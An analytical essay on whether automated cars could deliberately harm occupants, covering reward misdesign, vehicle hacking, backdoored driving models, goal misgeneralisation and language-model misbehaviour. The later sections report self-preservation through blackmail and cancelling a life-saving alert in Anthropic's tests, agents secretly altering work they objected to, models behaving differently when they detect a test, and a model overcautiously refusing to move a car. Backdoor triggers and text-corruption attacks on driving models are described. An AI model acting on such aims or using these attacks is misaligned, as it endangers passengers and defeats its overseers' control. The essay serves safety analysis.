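In 2024, Koopman and Widen found that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise mainly promoted their safety in terms of *positive risk balance*, meaning that automated driving does less harm overall than human driving. This criterion does not limit how much of the remaining harm falls on occupants. A fleet could meet it with a planner that puts occupants first, or with one that raises their risk to match other people's without making anyone safer.

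### The crash rate a reward function accepts

A company that openly decides how to distribute risk can at least defend its choice, but a reward function can contain a trade-off that nobody intended. Reinforcement learning adjusts a driving system to earn as much reward as possible, so if the function rewards the wrong behavior, better training makes the system better at that behavior.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such errors in 19 publications, ten of which they studied closely. They first checked whether each reward function matched the obvious human preference for a car that stays parked over one that sets out and crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison gave the crashing car the higher score.

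The function published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives one point for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, takes away 0.00002 points for a collision that does the greatest possible damage. They estimate that on a one-kilometre route, a car that stays parked scores 0, one that crashes scores 501 and one that arrives safely scores 1,003. The function therefore rewards setting out and crashing more than staying parked, although a crash still lowers the score by ending the trip and the chance to earn more points.

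The other two functions preferred the parked car, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. Their method uses a gamble. The car can stay parked, or it can set out with probability *p* of arriving safely and 1 − *p* of crashing halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of *p* at which both options have the same expected score *G*:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrives}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}$$

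One of these functions came from a 2018 project on crossing junctions. It takes away 0.01 points every fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gives 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing covers 20 metres and takes four seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds. The scores are then

$$G_{\text{arrives}} = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8, \quad G_{\text{crashes}} = -10 - 0.1 = -10.1, \quad G_{\text{parked}} = -1$$

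and the indifference point is

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} \approx 0.835$$

Under this reward function, a car that crashed once for about every five safe crossings would score as well as one that never moved. Such a car would travel about 110 metres per collision, counting the ten metres driven before the crash.

A system trained on this function could learn to drive much better than that, since arriving scores higher. But saving a second gains 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than arriving, so the system would accept an extra crash risk of about 1 in 220 to save one second. The planner that overtook the lorry in the earlier example would accept only 1 in 10 million for the same saving.

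None of the nine functions demanded driving even as safe as that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say nobody should judge by real-world standards.)

Researchers had a practical reason for keeping the penalties low. To make the junction function require 100,000 km between collisions, they would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about nine million. A system that crashes constantly early in training would then quickly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the system improves, so that training ends with the full penalty in place.

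Many of the functions also rewarded driving habits instead of results. Knox and colleagues were confident of this in 13 of the 19 publications, where systems earned or lost points for behaviour such as keeping to the middle of the lane. One function gave half a point for each overtake and subtracted a quarter of a point for each lane change and ten points for a collision. Forty overtakes with one lane change each would therefore offset the penalty for a collision. Another function penalised every lane change, even one that took the car further from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

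All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method may hide a bad trade-off, because a car can drive well in the situations its designers try and still give little weight to avoiding a crash in others.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that designers have to justify each trade-off. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. In the lorry example, overtaking saved 30 seconds and added two crashes per million attempts. If one crash in a hundred is fatal, the added risk of death costs about 23 cents. At $20 an hour, 30 seconds of a passenger's time is worth about 17 cents, so the car should stay behind the lorry.

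These findings describe academic research published up to 2020, mostly in simulators, and do not show what rewards robotaxi companies use today. Knox and colleagues worked out how much risk a finished reward function accepts, whereas with Geisslinger and colleagues' later planner, someone must set the maximum risk before the car drives.

### Which of these harms would be deliberate

A car that swerves into a wall to save ten pedestrians would still swerve if its occupant were certain to survive. Her death is therefore a foreseen side effect, not an intended one, even though someone programmed the choice openly and in advance. Assuming that automated cars never intend to harm their occupants does not rule out such a car.

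The answer changes if the car drives into the path of a runaway lorry to shield a crowd. The collision is then the means of stopping the lorry, as in the looped trolley problem, so on the cautious view taken earlier, any resulting harm to the occupants counts as deliberate.

A planner that distributes risk usually accepts danger to its occupants as a side effect of protecting others. Levelling down is an exception. The planner chooses the large gap over the medium one only because the large gap raises the occupant's risk to match the cyclist's. If the occupant's risk were the same with either gap, the planner would have no reason to prefer the large one. By the test that the formal definitions share, it intends to expose the occupant to more danger, although it gains nothing if she is actually hurt.

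A collision penalty that is too low does not make harm deliberate either. The trained system gains nothing from a crash and would prefer to arrive. If it predicts the risk and accepts it, the harm is foreseen. If it has simply learned to move in ways that earned points, it may not predict crashes at all, and then only its designers could have foreseen them. For them, the low penalty was a mistake, or a deliberate but non-malicious fault if they knew what it implied. (Training can also produce a wrong goal from a correct reward, but here the reward itself is wrong.)

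A small change can turn this kind of error into deliberate crashing. Suppose engineers reuse the junction function with a time limit of five minutes, and training counts later penalties in full. A car stuck behind a broken-down bus for the whole five minutes loses 15 points. If it drives into the bus at once, it loses only about 10, because the collision ends the episode and the waiting penalty with it. A system that had learned this would crash deliberately to avoid the waiting penalty, and would not crash if the episode were about to end anyway. With the original limit of 20 seconds, waiting loses only 1 point, so crashing is always worse. With a collision penalty of nine million points, the car would have to face a wait of almost six years before crashing lost fewer points.

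## People who could use the car against its occupants

The planner that drives into a broken-down bus to escape a waiting penalty has a harmful aim that nobody intended. A person who wants to hurt a car's occupants can also use the car to do it. The intent is then the person's, and the driving system may have no harmful aim.

### The Jeep takeover

In July 2015, a magazine reported that two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had remotely taken control of a 2014 Jeep while a man was driving it on a highway. eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears* (2015) described the demonstration as a mortal danger to the driver and everyone around him. The researchers could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the regulator's report closing its inquiry.

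The weakness was a communications port that somebody had unintentionally left open in the car's internet-connected radio. The open port counts as a non-malicious fault in the 2004 fault taxonomy, but it gave malicious people access to the car.

Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles two days after the magazine article appeared. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015) argued that an attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. It added that the company had not determined that the weakness was a "Defect", and estimated that 0% of the vehicles had the defect. Waymo put 100% on the same form for its school-bus recall. Either answer would have been defensible for the Jeep, because the recalled vehicles had the vulnerable radios but the company knew of no injuries from an attack.

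NHTSA reviewed 30 reports of theft or odd behaviour that owners believed or suspected was caused by hacking. Of these, 26 arrived after the magazine article. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, but three involved stalled engines and one sudden acceleration. NHTSA did not confirm hacking in any of them. Like Mike Johns in his circling Waymo, the owners noticed something strange and could only guess at the cause.

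The Jeep had no automated driving system. In a robotaxi, software already does all the steering and braking, and the occupants may have no wheel or pedals they could use to resist an attacker.

### Rating an attacker

Fiat Chrysler's argument was about skill, access and time, whereas a hazard analysis would have been about how often the radio fails. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, provides a procedure for making the first kind of argument. Breier and Hou describe the steps in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). Analysts list what needs protecting, such as braking commands, and work out how somebody could compromise it. They rate the possible damage to safety, finances, operation and privacy, trace the paths an attacker could take, and rate how feasible each path is. They combine the damage and feasibility ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether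 to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard lets companies choose how to rate an attack's feasibility. One of its example methods adds up points for five factors, and harder attacks get more points.

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | Hardest for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less (0) | More than six months (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0) | Several experts (8) |
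| Knowledge of the system | Public (0) | Strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0) | Difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Several custom-made tools (9) |

A total of 13 or less means that an attack is highly feasible, and 25 or more means that its feasibility is very low. Suppose several experts need up to six months to find a way into a robotaxi's brakes. They use public information and standard equipment, and can reach the car over a mobile network whenever they like. The attack scores 17 for time and 8 for expertise, so its feasibility is very low. If they publish what they did and a merely proficient person can repeat it within a week, the score falls to

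$$1 + 3 = 4$$

and the attack is highly feasible. If the damage would be "major", the second-highest level, the risk value rises from 1 to 4, although nothing in the car has changed. Failure rates don't behave like this. A connector doesn't corrode faster because somebody has published a paper about corrosion.

The need for physical access gives occupants only limited protection. A stranger may have only minutes with a victim's car, but can buy a part of the same type and study it for as long as necessary. Two of the standard's three example methods still rate every attack that needs physical access as very low in feasibility. Breier and Hou criticise this because it ignores how well the part is protected. Robotaxis also give more people access, since any paying passenger can be alone in the cabin, and tampering by one passenger may harm the next.

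The five factors don't include motive, but analysts still have to consider who might want to attack a car and why, because that affects which attacks they think of. An owner might endanger others by disabling a speed limiter or a safety monitor, but owners are easy to overlook because few people would sabotage their own car.

Attackers also undermine the argument that separate failures rarely coincide. *Modelling Safety of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs) under Cyber-Attacks* (Kosari, Popov and Roy, 2023) describes a model of a car with a perception system and a separate safety monitor that takes over when the car is in danger. Without attacks, the chance of an accident within 100 hours of driving was about 0.4%. When attacks made the monitor ten times as likely to fail on hazards the car had detected, the chance rose to 14%. Exploiting any one of the model's other four weaknesses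 alone made almost no difference, but exploiting all five together raised the chance above 90%.

These percentages are not forecasts, because Kosari and colleagues had no data to support their assumptions that an attack occurs every ten hours on average and that half of attacks succeed. The more useful result is that four weaknesses an analyst might dismiss individually became very dangerous in combination.

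Protection against chance failures may not help against an attacker. Breier and Hou point out that researchers have successfully attacked microcontrollers certified to ASIL D, the strictest grade in ISO 26262. Companies can reduce this gap by comparing their hazard analysis with their threat analysis. *SaSeVAL* (2021) describes a process in which safety experts check the events in the hazard analysis against the damage scenarios in the threat analysis, some of which appear only in the threat analysis.

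### What Regulation 155 requires

After researchers hacked several production vehicles, regulators made this kind of analysis compulsory in many countries. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets conditions a manufacturer must meet before it can sell a type of vehicle. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*.

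A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development until the last vehicle of the type leaves the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must assess the risks for each vehicle type, including risks from suppliers, and test its protections. The approval authority then tests a vehicle itself or together with the manufacturer. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat on a list in the regulation's annex.

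That list includes outsiders who break in over the internet, employees who abuse their access to the company's servers, forged software updates, false messages to the car, and parts "engineered to enable an attack". It also includes people who unknowingly help an attacker, such as a mechanic tricked into loading harmful software.

After the sale, manufacturers must still monitor vehicles for attacks, keep data that would let investigators analyse an attack, and report to the authority at least once a year. By contrast, Fiat Chrysler's regulator had to sort through owners' complaints to find out whether anybody had attacked a car.

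The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. The definition doesn't mention a person, so a driving model with a harmful aim of its own would arguably count as a threat. But the regulation's examples concern human attackers and the weaknesses they could use, and a manufacturer could work through all of them without considering the aims of its own planner.

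### Models with a hidden trigger

The list includes software that somebody manipulates before an update, even though the update process works correctly. This is a particular problem for trained models. A car can check that a new model came from its manufacturer, but the manufacturer may not know that somebody has tampered with the model.

An attacker could create a *backdoor* by altering the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or some of the examples it learns from. The model then behaves normally until a certain trigger appears, such as an object or a phrase, and does something the attacker chose. A backdoor resembles a logic bomb, but there may be no suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find.

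*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a research driving system in which a video model predicts how the scene ahead will develop and a second model uses the prediction to plan a path. The researchers tampered with 5% of the sequences they used to fine-tune the video model. It still performed about as well as an untampered one on ordinary scenes. But in 86.2% of tests where an oncoming delivery rider with a particular appearance was in view, the video model left the rider out of its prediction, and the second model planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped.

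The researchers used recorded driving scenes and open research models, so they did not show that anyone could do this to a robotaxi on the road. A commercial car would probably also have other sensors and checks. The result is still worrying for anyone who audits only the planner, because the second model had learned from clean driving examples and its training records would have contained nothing suspicious.

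A trigger need not be an object. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) describes a driving model that responds to the way nearby vehicles move, and makes a sudden, dangerous left turn when they follow a particular pattern. Research on such attacks is still young. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls them largely unexplored for driving systems based on vision-language models. (Hostile text can also influence driving models, without any tampering in training.)

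Ordinary road testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because a test fleet could drive for years without meeting the trigger by chance. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in front of a particular car on a particular day, and every car running the same model will be vulnerable.

The tampered system in *BadDreamer* predicts a clear road and plans accordingly, much like the planner whose risk estimator wrongly gave tailgating a risk of zero. It doesn't intend to hit anyone, so the no-intent assumption would be true of it even if a murderer had arranged the crash. The assumption could be false if somebody instead changed the reward function to reward crashes whenever the trigger was present. Training could then produce a planner that aimed to crash, as the one with the sign error did.

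### Attacks that need no hacking

People can also exploit software that is working as its makers intended. In January 2026, a man attacked a Waymo car carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which retells a New York Times report. He punched the windows and screamed at the passengers for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's cars don't move when somebody is standing too close, so the man could hold the passengers there by staying near the car. Support staff told them to stay inside. After six minutes he stepped far enough away for the car to drive off.

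A car that pushed past anyone who blocked it would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes run over a confused pedestrian. The car's caution may also have helped another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, when five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles and tried to open its doors. He said he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet or phone.

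An attacker with access to a company's own remote systems could affect many more cars. In spring 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, some in fast-moving traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because cars were passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and gave "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, without explaining it. If the cars stopped because a shared system failed, a dishonest employee with access to that system might be able to stop them deliberately.

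As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attack through an automated driving system injuring an occupant. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* attributes the industry's recent problems to software faults, poor decisions and outages. It cites a September 2026 investigation that found dozens of injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers in the previous year, often from sudden braking for debris that wasn't there. An attack could have gone unrecognised, but ordinary errors have clearly hurt far more people.

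This record is less informative about attacks than it would be about chance failures. If *n* independent trips pass without a particular failure, a statistician can be 95% confident that its rate per trip is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

For ten million trips, that is three in ten million. The calculation assumes that future trips will resemble past ones, but somebody who discovers a weakness tomorrow can use it the day after, and the earlier trips don't limit how often they do so. The Jeep's record would also have looked reassuring before the 2015 demonstration.

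### Motives, and whose job it is to stop them

A contract killer could crash a car to make a murder look like an accident, and an extortionist could threaten a crash unless the passenger or the company paid. Others might stage collisions for the insurance money or cause several at once to keep the police busy. An AI system working for a criminal, or pursuing some goal of its own, could have similar reasons to take over a car it does not normally drive.

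Car makers can't be responsible for preventing every crime that involves a car. If "safe" meant that nothing bad could happen, a safe car would have to police everyone around it. Few people would want a taxi that wouldn't move because its software had classified the passenger as a thief. It makes more sense for separate systems to look for terrorists, and for the car's safeguards to cover what the car itself does.

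The car maker is responsible for preventing crashes and unwanted detours. Formal rules about safe distances could prevent some deliberate collisions, whatever the motive. The car could also check that it is running only approved software and stay off if it isn't. This would be a good defence against an intruder who replaces the software, but if the check fails at 110 km/h, the car still needs a safe way to stop.

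But verifying the software only shows that the company approved it. The company may have approved a model without knowing that a supplier had tampered with the training data. The check also doesn't protect against false messages from outside, an employee who abuses a remote-control system, or someone standing in front of the car. So even if a company has good evidence that its planner has no harmful aim, it needs separate evidence about the people who supply its data and parts, and about anyone who can send the car instructions or control what its sensors detect.

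## Whether training could produce aims against occupants

Suppose that nobody has tampered with a robotaxi's software and that its engineers wrote the reward function correctly. Training could still, in principle, leave the system with an aim that hurting its occupants would serve. The argument that this won't happen has four premises:

1. The system does not represent its occupants as people who can be hurt.
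2. It has no aim beyond the drive.
3. Nothing in its training rewards harm.
4. Testing would reveal a harmful aim if there were one.

A system would deliberately harm its passengers only if all four premises were false. It would have to understand that passengers can be injured and have a reason to injure them, its training would have to produce that reason, and the tests would have to miss it. If each premise had a one in ten chance of being false, and these chances were independent, all four would be false in one case in 10,000.

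But the chances may not be independent, because using a vision-language-action model could weaken all four premises at once. Most of these models are trained partly on general text, which includes a great deal about how people hurt each other, while a narrow driving network learns only from driving. A premise that holds for the narrow network may therefore fail for a vision-language-action model.

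### Benign and malign failures

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, distinguish two ways a system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. In a *benign* failure, it can't handle the situation and performs badly. In a *malign* failure, it stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended.

Suppose two robotaxis meet heavy snow for the first time. One loses track of the lane, weaves and slides into a ditch. The other drives faultlessly to the company's depot with its passenger still aboard, because training happened to give it the goal of reaching places that look like the depot. The first failure is benign and the second is malign, although the passenger in the ditch is worse off, because the terms describe what the system was doing rather than how badly it turned out. A benign failure can easily kill someone. A malign failure is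 deliberate harm only if injuring the occupants is the system's goal or a means to it.

The line between benign and malign is not always clear. A system might predict what a person wants and then search all available strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, a powerful search may find a strategy that fits it perfectly but that the person would hate. An ordinary estimation error would then have produced a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. The planner that drove between the cones had a milder version of this problem, since it searched efficiently for the plan that scored best, but the scoring was slightly wrong.

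There is an argument that malign failures should be rarer than benign ones, and easier to find. Training improves only the parts of a network that affect its output on the training examples. A part that hardly ever affects the output in training therefore can't become skilful, and pursuing a bad goal competently takes skill. So a malign failure would have to draw on abilities that the network already used for ordinary purposes in training. Engineers could look for those abilities by studying the network on its ordinary training data, without guessing which rare situation might set off the failure.

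By this argument, a narrow driving network probably couldn't competently carry out a plot that involved holding back its brake lights until a lorry was close and putting off a passenger who had pressed the stop button. It gets constant practice at judging gaps, predicting other vehicles and braking, but none at those actions. The argument is weaker for a simple crash. A network that avoids collisions well has learned to predict what causes them, and causing one on purpose would take the same ability, which the planner with the sign error already had.

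The argument also depends on the network having been trained only on driving. A language model is trained to predict text, and a lot of text is about lying, revenge and sabotage. Nobody knows how much of what it learns from that text would carry over to choosing a path for a car, but the argument is much weaker for a model trained this way.

### Whether the system represents its occupants

A narrow network plausibly does not represent its occupants as people who can be hurt. It is trained on road scenes and the paths that cars took through them. Passengers may affect its driving only through a limit on how hard it should brake or turn, and it may drive an empty car exactly as it drives a full one. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a network with no representation of passengers can't intend to injure them.

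The car can still intend to crash, as the planner with the sign error did even though it had no variable for a person. If such a crash counts as harm in itself, the premise can be true of a car that deliberately harms its occupants.

The premise is harder to defend for a driving model built on a language model, which has almost certainly learned that people get hurt in car crashes. Defenders of the premise could reply that the model doesn't use this knowledge to choose its path. Teymoorianfard and colleagues break down the explanations that NVIDIA's Alpamayo models generate for their driving into an object, its relation to the car, an implication and a plan. In their example, which doesn't mention the car's occupants, the object is the vehicle ahead, the implication is a risk of collision, and the plan is to slow down.

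That supports the premise only weakly, because a stated reason may have little to do with the path or the scene. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) cites results from the DriveBench benchmark showing that plausible answers about driving can rest on general knowledge or cues in the text without being reliably connected to the images.

### Whether it has an aim beyond the drive

Many driving networks plan only a short way ahead. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that predict a path for just the next five seconds. A grudge against a passenger or a plan to discredit the company would have to last from one trip to the next, and a narrow network that starts afresh each time has nowhere to store it.

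The best objection is that a system could harm its occupants without having any aim beyond the drive. A crash can happen within five seconds, and the planner that braked to empty its seats aimed only to complete rides. The premise rules out long-term schemes, but it doesn't rule out harm as a means of doing the job.

A model that understands language could in principle pursue longer plans. In simulation, You and colleagues gave six such systems tasks such as remembering a parking space, visiting another and returning to the first. Other tasks were to visit places in a given order, or to go to a particular alternative if a space was occupied. The systems made 504 attempts in total and completed none. A system that can't follow a three-step plan it has been given is unlikely to be carrying out a plan of its own.

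This evidence may stop applying, because general-purpose models are starting to be able to drive. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them steer a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course of cones at low speed, with a human ready to brake. The models probably had no training specific to driving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, in just under five minutes. In each of the other ten attempts, the human had to brake before the car got halfway.

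These failures look like mistakes, and nothing suggests that any model was trying to hit something. In eight attempts, the model misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on. In others, it committed to a manoeuvre too early or acted on an image that was out of date because the car had kept moving while the model processed it. Even so, a model with a much wider range of possible aims than a driving network can now just about control a car.

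### When a correct reward leaves the wrong goal

Almost everything in training discourages harm, which is the best support for the premise that nothing in training rewards it. The drivers a network imitates very rarely crash on purpose, and in simulation the network loses points for hitting something. A badly written reward can undo this, and even a correct one doesn't guarantee that the system learns the goal its designers intended.

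Suppose a company rewards its system only for delivering passengers safely. On nearly every training trip, the vehicle ahead behaves sensibly. A system that has learned to do whatever the vehicle ahead does then earns as much as one that has learned to keep its passengers safe. Say the vehicle ahead does something dangerous to copy on one trip in 100,000. Over 10,000 training trips, the chance that this never happens is

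$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.90$$

So there is a 90% chance that the two systems never receive different rewards. Later, a taxi follows a lorry towards a flooded underpass that the lorry is high enough to get through. The taxi detects the water but still drives in, keeping a perfect distance behind the lorry.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. If the taxi had instead mistaken the water for wet asphalt, its abilities would have failed, which researchers call *capability misgeneralisation*.

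The original studies used small agents in simulated worlds. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent made the same mistake as the taxi behind the lorry: it kept following, even while losing points.

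Better engineering can make this kind of failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Improving that model should reduce failures of capability, but if the system has learned a biased sense of what is valuable, it will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a planner that sought collisions would find them more reliably with a better risk estimator.

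The taxi did not harm its passenger deliberately, since it would also have followed the lorry on a dry road. Few learned goals could lead to deliberate harm through goal misgeneralisation, because injuring or frightening an occupant would have to advance the goal, and pursuing it would also have to earn a perfect score in training, where injuries lower the score.

Training might produce the goal of ending each trip with empty seats. If every passenger in training stays aboard until the destination, then arriving safely and emptying the seats always happen together, so even a correct reward can't distinguish between the two goals. (The earlier planner that braked to empty its seats was different, because its reward wrongly gave credit when riders fled.) On the road, a system with this goal could achieve it early by frightening passengers into leaving. A narrow network would be unlikely to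 discover this, because no passenger left early in training and it had no chance to learn what makes people leave. A model that was also trained on text about frightened people might have learned it from the text.

Designers can reduce the risk by varying the training, here by including trips where passengers get out early and giving no reward for them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates another approach, in which an agent learns to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask an expert for help instead of acting. Robotaxi companies already employ remote staff who could be the expert. But the taxi behind the lorry would have to recognise the flooded underpass as unfamiliar, and it might not, because following a lorry is routine.

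### Harmful behaviour that no reward taught

A different objection to the premise about rewards applies to models built on a language model. Harmful behaviour in these models may come from what they learned before being trained to drive.

The best-known evidence comes from tests that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran in 2025 on 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025) described the tests for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. In one fictional scenario, a model with access to a company's emails learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest reported rate, at 79%.

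In another scenario, closer to the question of harm to occupants, a model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved the life of an executive who planned to replace it. According to Nolan, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to the executive's death. A model that cancelled the alert to avoid being replaced would be using the death as a means, which is deliberate harm by any of the definitions.

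The researchers deliberately made these situations artificial, and called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". They forced the models to choose between failing at their goal and doing harm, whereas a real workplace usually offers other options. The percentages therefore show what the models would do when limited to those two choices, and are little evidence of how often such behaviour would happen elsewhere.

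Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail matters more for cars than the percentages do. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in 2026, considered two possible causes. Faulty rewards in the later stages of training might have encouraged the behaviour, or it might have come from the original pre-trained model and later training failed to discourage it. Anthropic now believes the second was largely responsible. Most of its training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chat, which had not prepared the models to act on their own with tools.

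If that is right, a company could check every reward it used, find nothing wrong, and still have a model that harms people in some situations. More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

General-purpose agents have continued to exceed their authority in 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that some models in simulated workplaces secretly altered work they objected to. It also cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

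### What driving models do with harmful instructions

None of those models was driving. A more direct check is to give a driving model a malicious instruction and see whether it obeys. Teymoorianfard and colleagues did this with clearly written text in *ReasonBreak*, the May 2026 study of Alpamayo models, and the models mostly ignored it. With neutral text, the best path the model predicted was on average 0.93 metres from the one actually driven. With malicious text, the average was between 0.84 and 0.88 metres, so the driving was slightly better, if anything.

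Badly written text had a much greater effect. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and added typos, while keeping the intended meaning. They tried up to 100 such corruptions on each scene. At least one of them pushed the older model's path more than a metre further off in 34% of scenes, compared with 12% for the newer model, Alpamayo 1.5. Starting with malicious text made little difference, raising the older model's figure only to 35%.

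Small errors also built up over a whole drive. In simulations that corrupted the text in a new random way at every step, the older model's car went significantly off course in 72% of drives and the newer one's in 48%. Simple software that cleaned up the text before the model received it made the attacks much less successful.

A typing error affected the models more than an instruction to hurt people did, as one would expect from benign failures. If the models had a hidden readiness to hurt people, the instruction should have had the larger effect.

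But a model may ignore a malicious instruction because it ignores most instructions. You et al. tested for this by starting a car twice in the same scene with opposite but feasible instructions, such as to turn left or go straight on. In their main simulator, 93.2% of the successful runs failed when repeated with the opposite instruction, so the car was often doing what it would have done anyway. In reconstructions of real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 drove safely every time, but opposite instructions moved its path by a median of only 15 centimetres. The model's lack of response to malicious text in *ReasonBreak* is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to do harm.

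You et al. also made six requests that conflicted with safety, the law or what was physically possible, including parking in an occupied space, overtaking dangerously and following another car with a gap of less than a second. Alpamayo 1.5 did what it should not have done in two of the six cases. Of the other six systems, one did so once and the rest never did. Two in six is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%. The two cases might not be obedience, since the scoring recorded what the car did and it might have done the same without the request.

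A system called SimLingo carried out none of the six requests, but it also failed to drive safely in any of them, so its disobedience was not a sign of good judgement. In a separate test, a simulated car running Alpamayo 1.5 overtook a slow truck after being told to stay behind it, and the model's text described completing the pass. A passenger might see this as defiance, but the text is weak evidence of that because it does not always match the driving. In another test, the same model was told to keep its lane and did so while describing a lane change.

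As driving models get better at following instructions, they will probably also get better at following bad ones. *SafeDriveVLA* trains a model to follow safe navigation signals and to recognise when a signal conflicts with the scene around the car. This would help against an instruction to turn into a wall, but it would help less against an aim the model had acquired itself, because there would be no outside signal to compare with the scene.

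### Whether testing would reveal a harmful aim

Testing is most convincing for a narrow network. Engineers can run the network on the same recorded scene thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. A network trained only on road scenes has learned nothing about tests that could make it drive better during one, so its behavior in a realistic simulation should be a fair guide to its behavior in similar conditions on the road.

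The words "similar conditions" are the problem because the follow-the-leader taxi would pass every test in which the vehicle ahead behaved sensibly, no matter how many miles it drove.

A model with general knowledge may also be able to detect that it is being tested, and Lynch and colleagues warn that it may behave differently if it does. Some of the tested models' outputs included statements that they might be in an evaluation. The absence of such statements from the other models doesn't prove that they hadn't detected one, and a model's stated reasons can't settle the matter either.

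In physical tests, Ramabadran and colleagues found that whether the models would drive at all depended on how they framed the task. GPT-6 Astra often refused to move a car in an empty parking lot. The researchers contrast this with a separate test on a robot arm, in which the same model refused only two of 100 harmful instructions. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have thought the model extremely cautious or the reverse, depending on which they saw.

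A system can also do well on a test because its training was too similar to the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail after training on invented scenarios designed to tempt it, but that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from that training. A car company that trains on its test scenarios could easily overestimate its system's safety in the same way.

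Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour seems to work better than teaching the behaviour alone. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on examples of a model resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but adding the model's thoughts about its values to those examples reduced it to 3%. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. A car company that builds on a general model with this limitation can't rely on the developer's audits to exclude that risk.

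### What carries over to cars

The blackmail rates don't apply to a system that turns camera images into the next few seconds of a path. Those scenarios gave a model a written goal, a threat to its existence, a secret to use against somebody and a way to send messages, and the driving system has none of these. Some of the four premises are uncertain even for such a narrow network, but for it to learn to hurt passengers deliberately, training would have to leave that goal unpenalised and produce skills it never exercised. Errors in the network's priorities and perception are far more likely.

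Two findings about general models do apply to driving models built on them. Harmful behaviour can come from the original model even when no later reward encouraged it, so a record of the driving rewards is incomplete evidence of whether the driving model will behave harmfully. A model that behaves well on one kind of test may not behave well on another.

How much this matters depends on what the language model does in the car. Waymo's only provides suggestions to a separate driving system, which limits the effect of a bad one, whereas Alpamayo's helps produce the car's path. If developers use a large model to train a smaller one for the car, the smaller model may not learn everything the large one did, but they would have to test whether it had learned an unwanted tendency.

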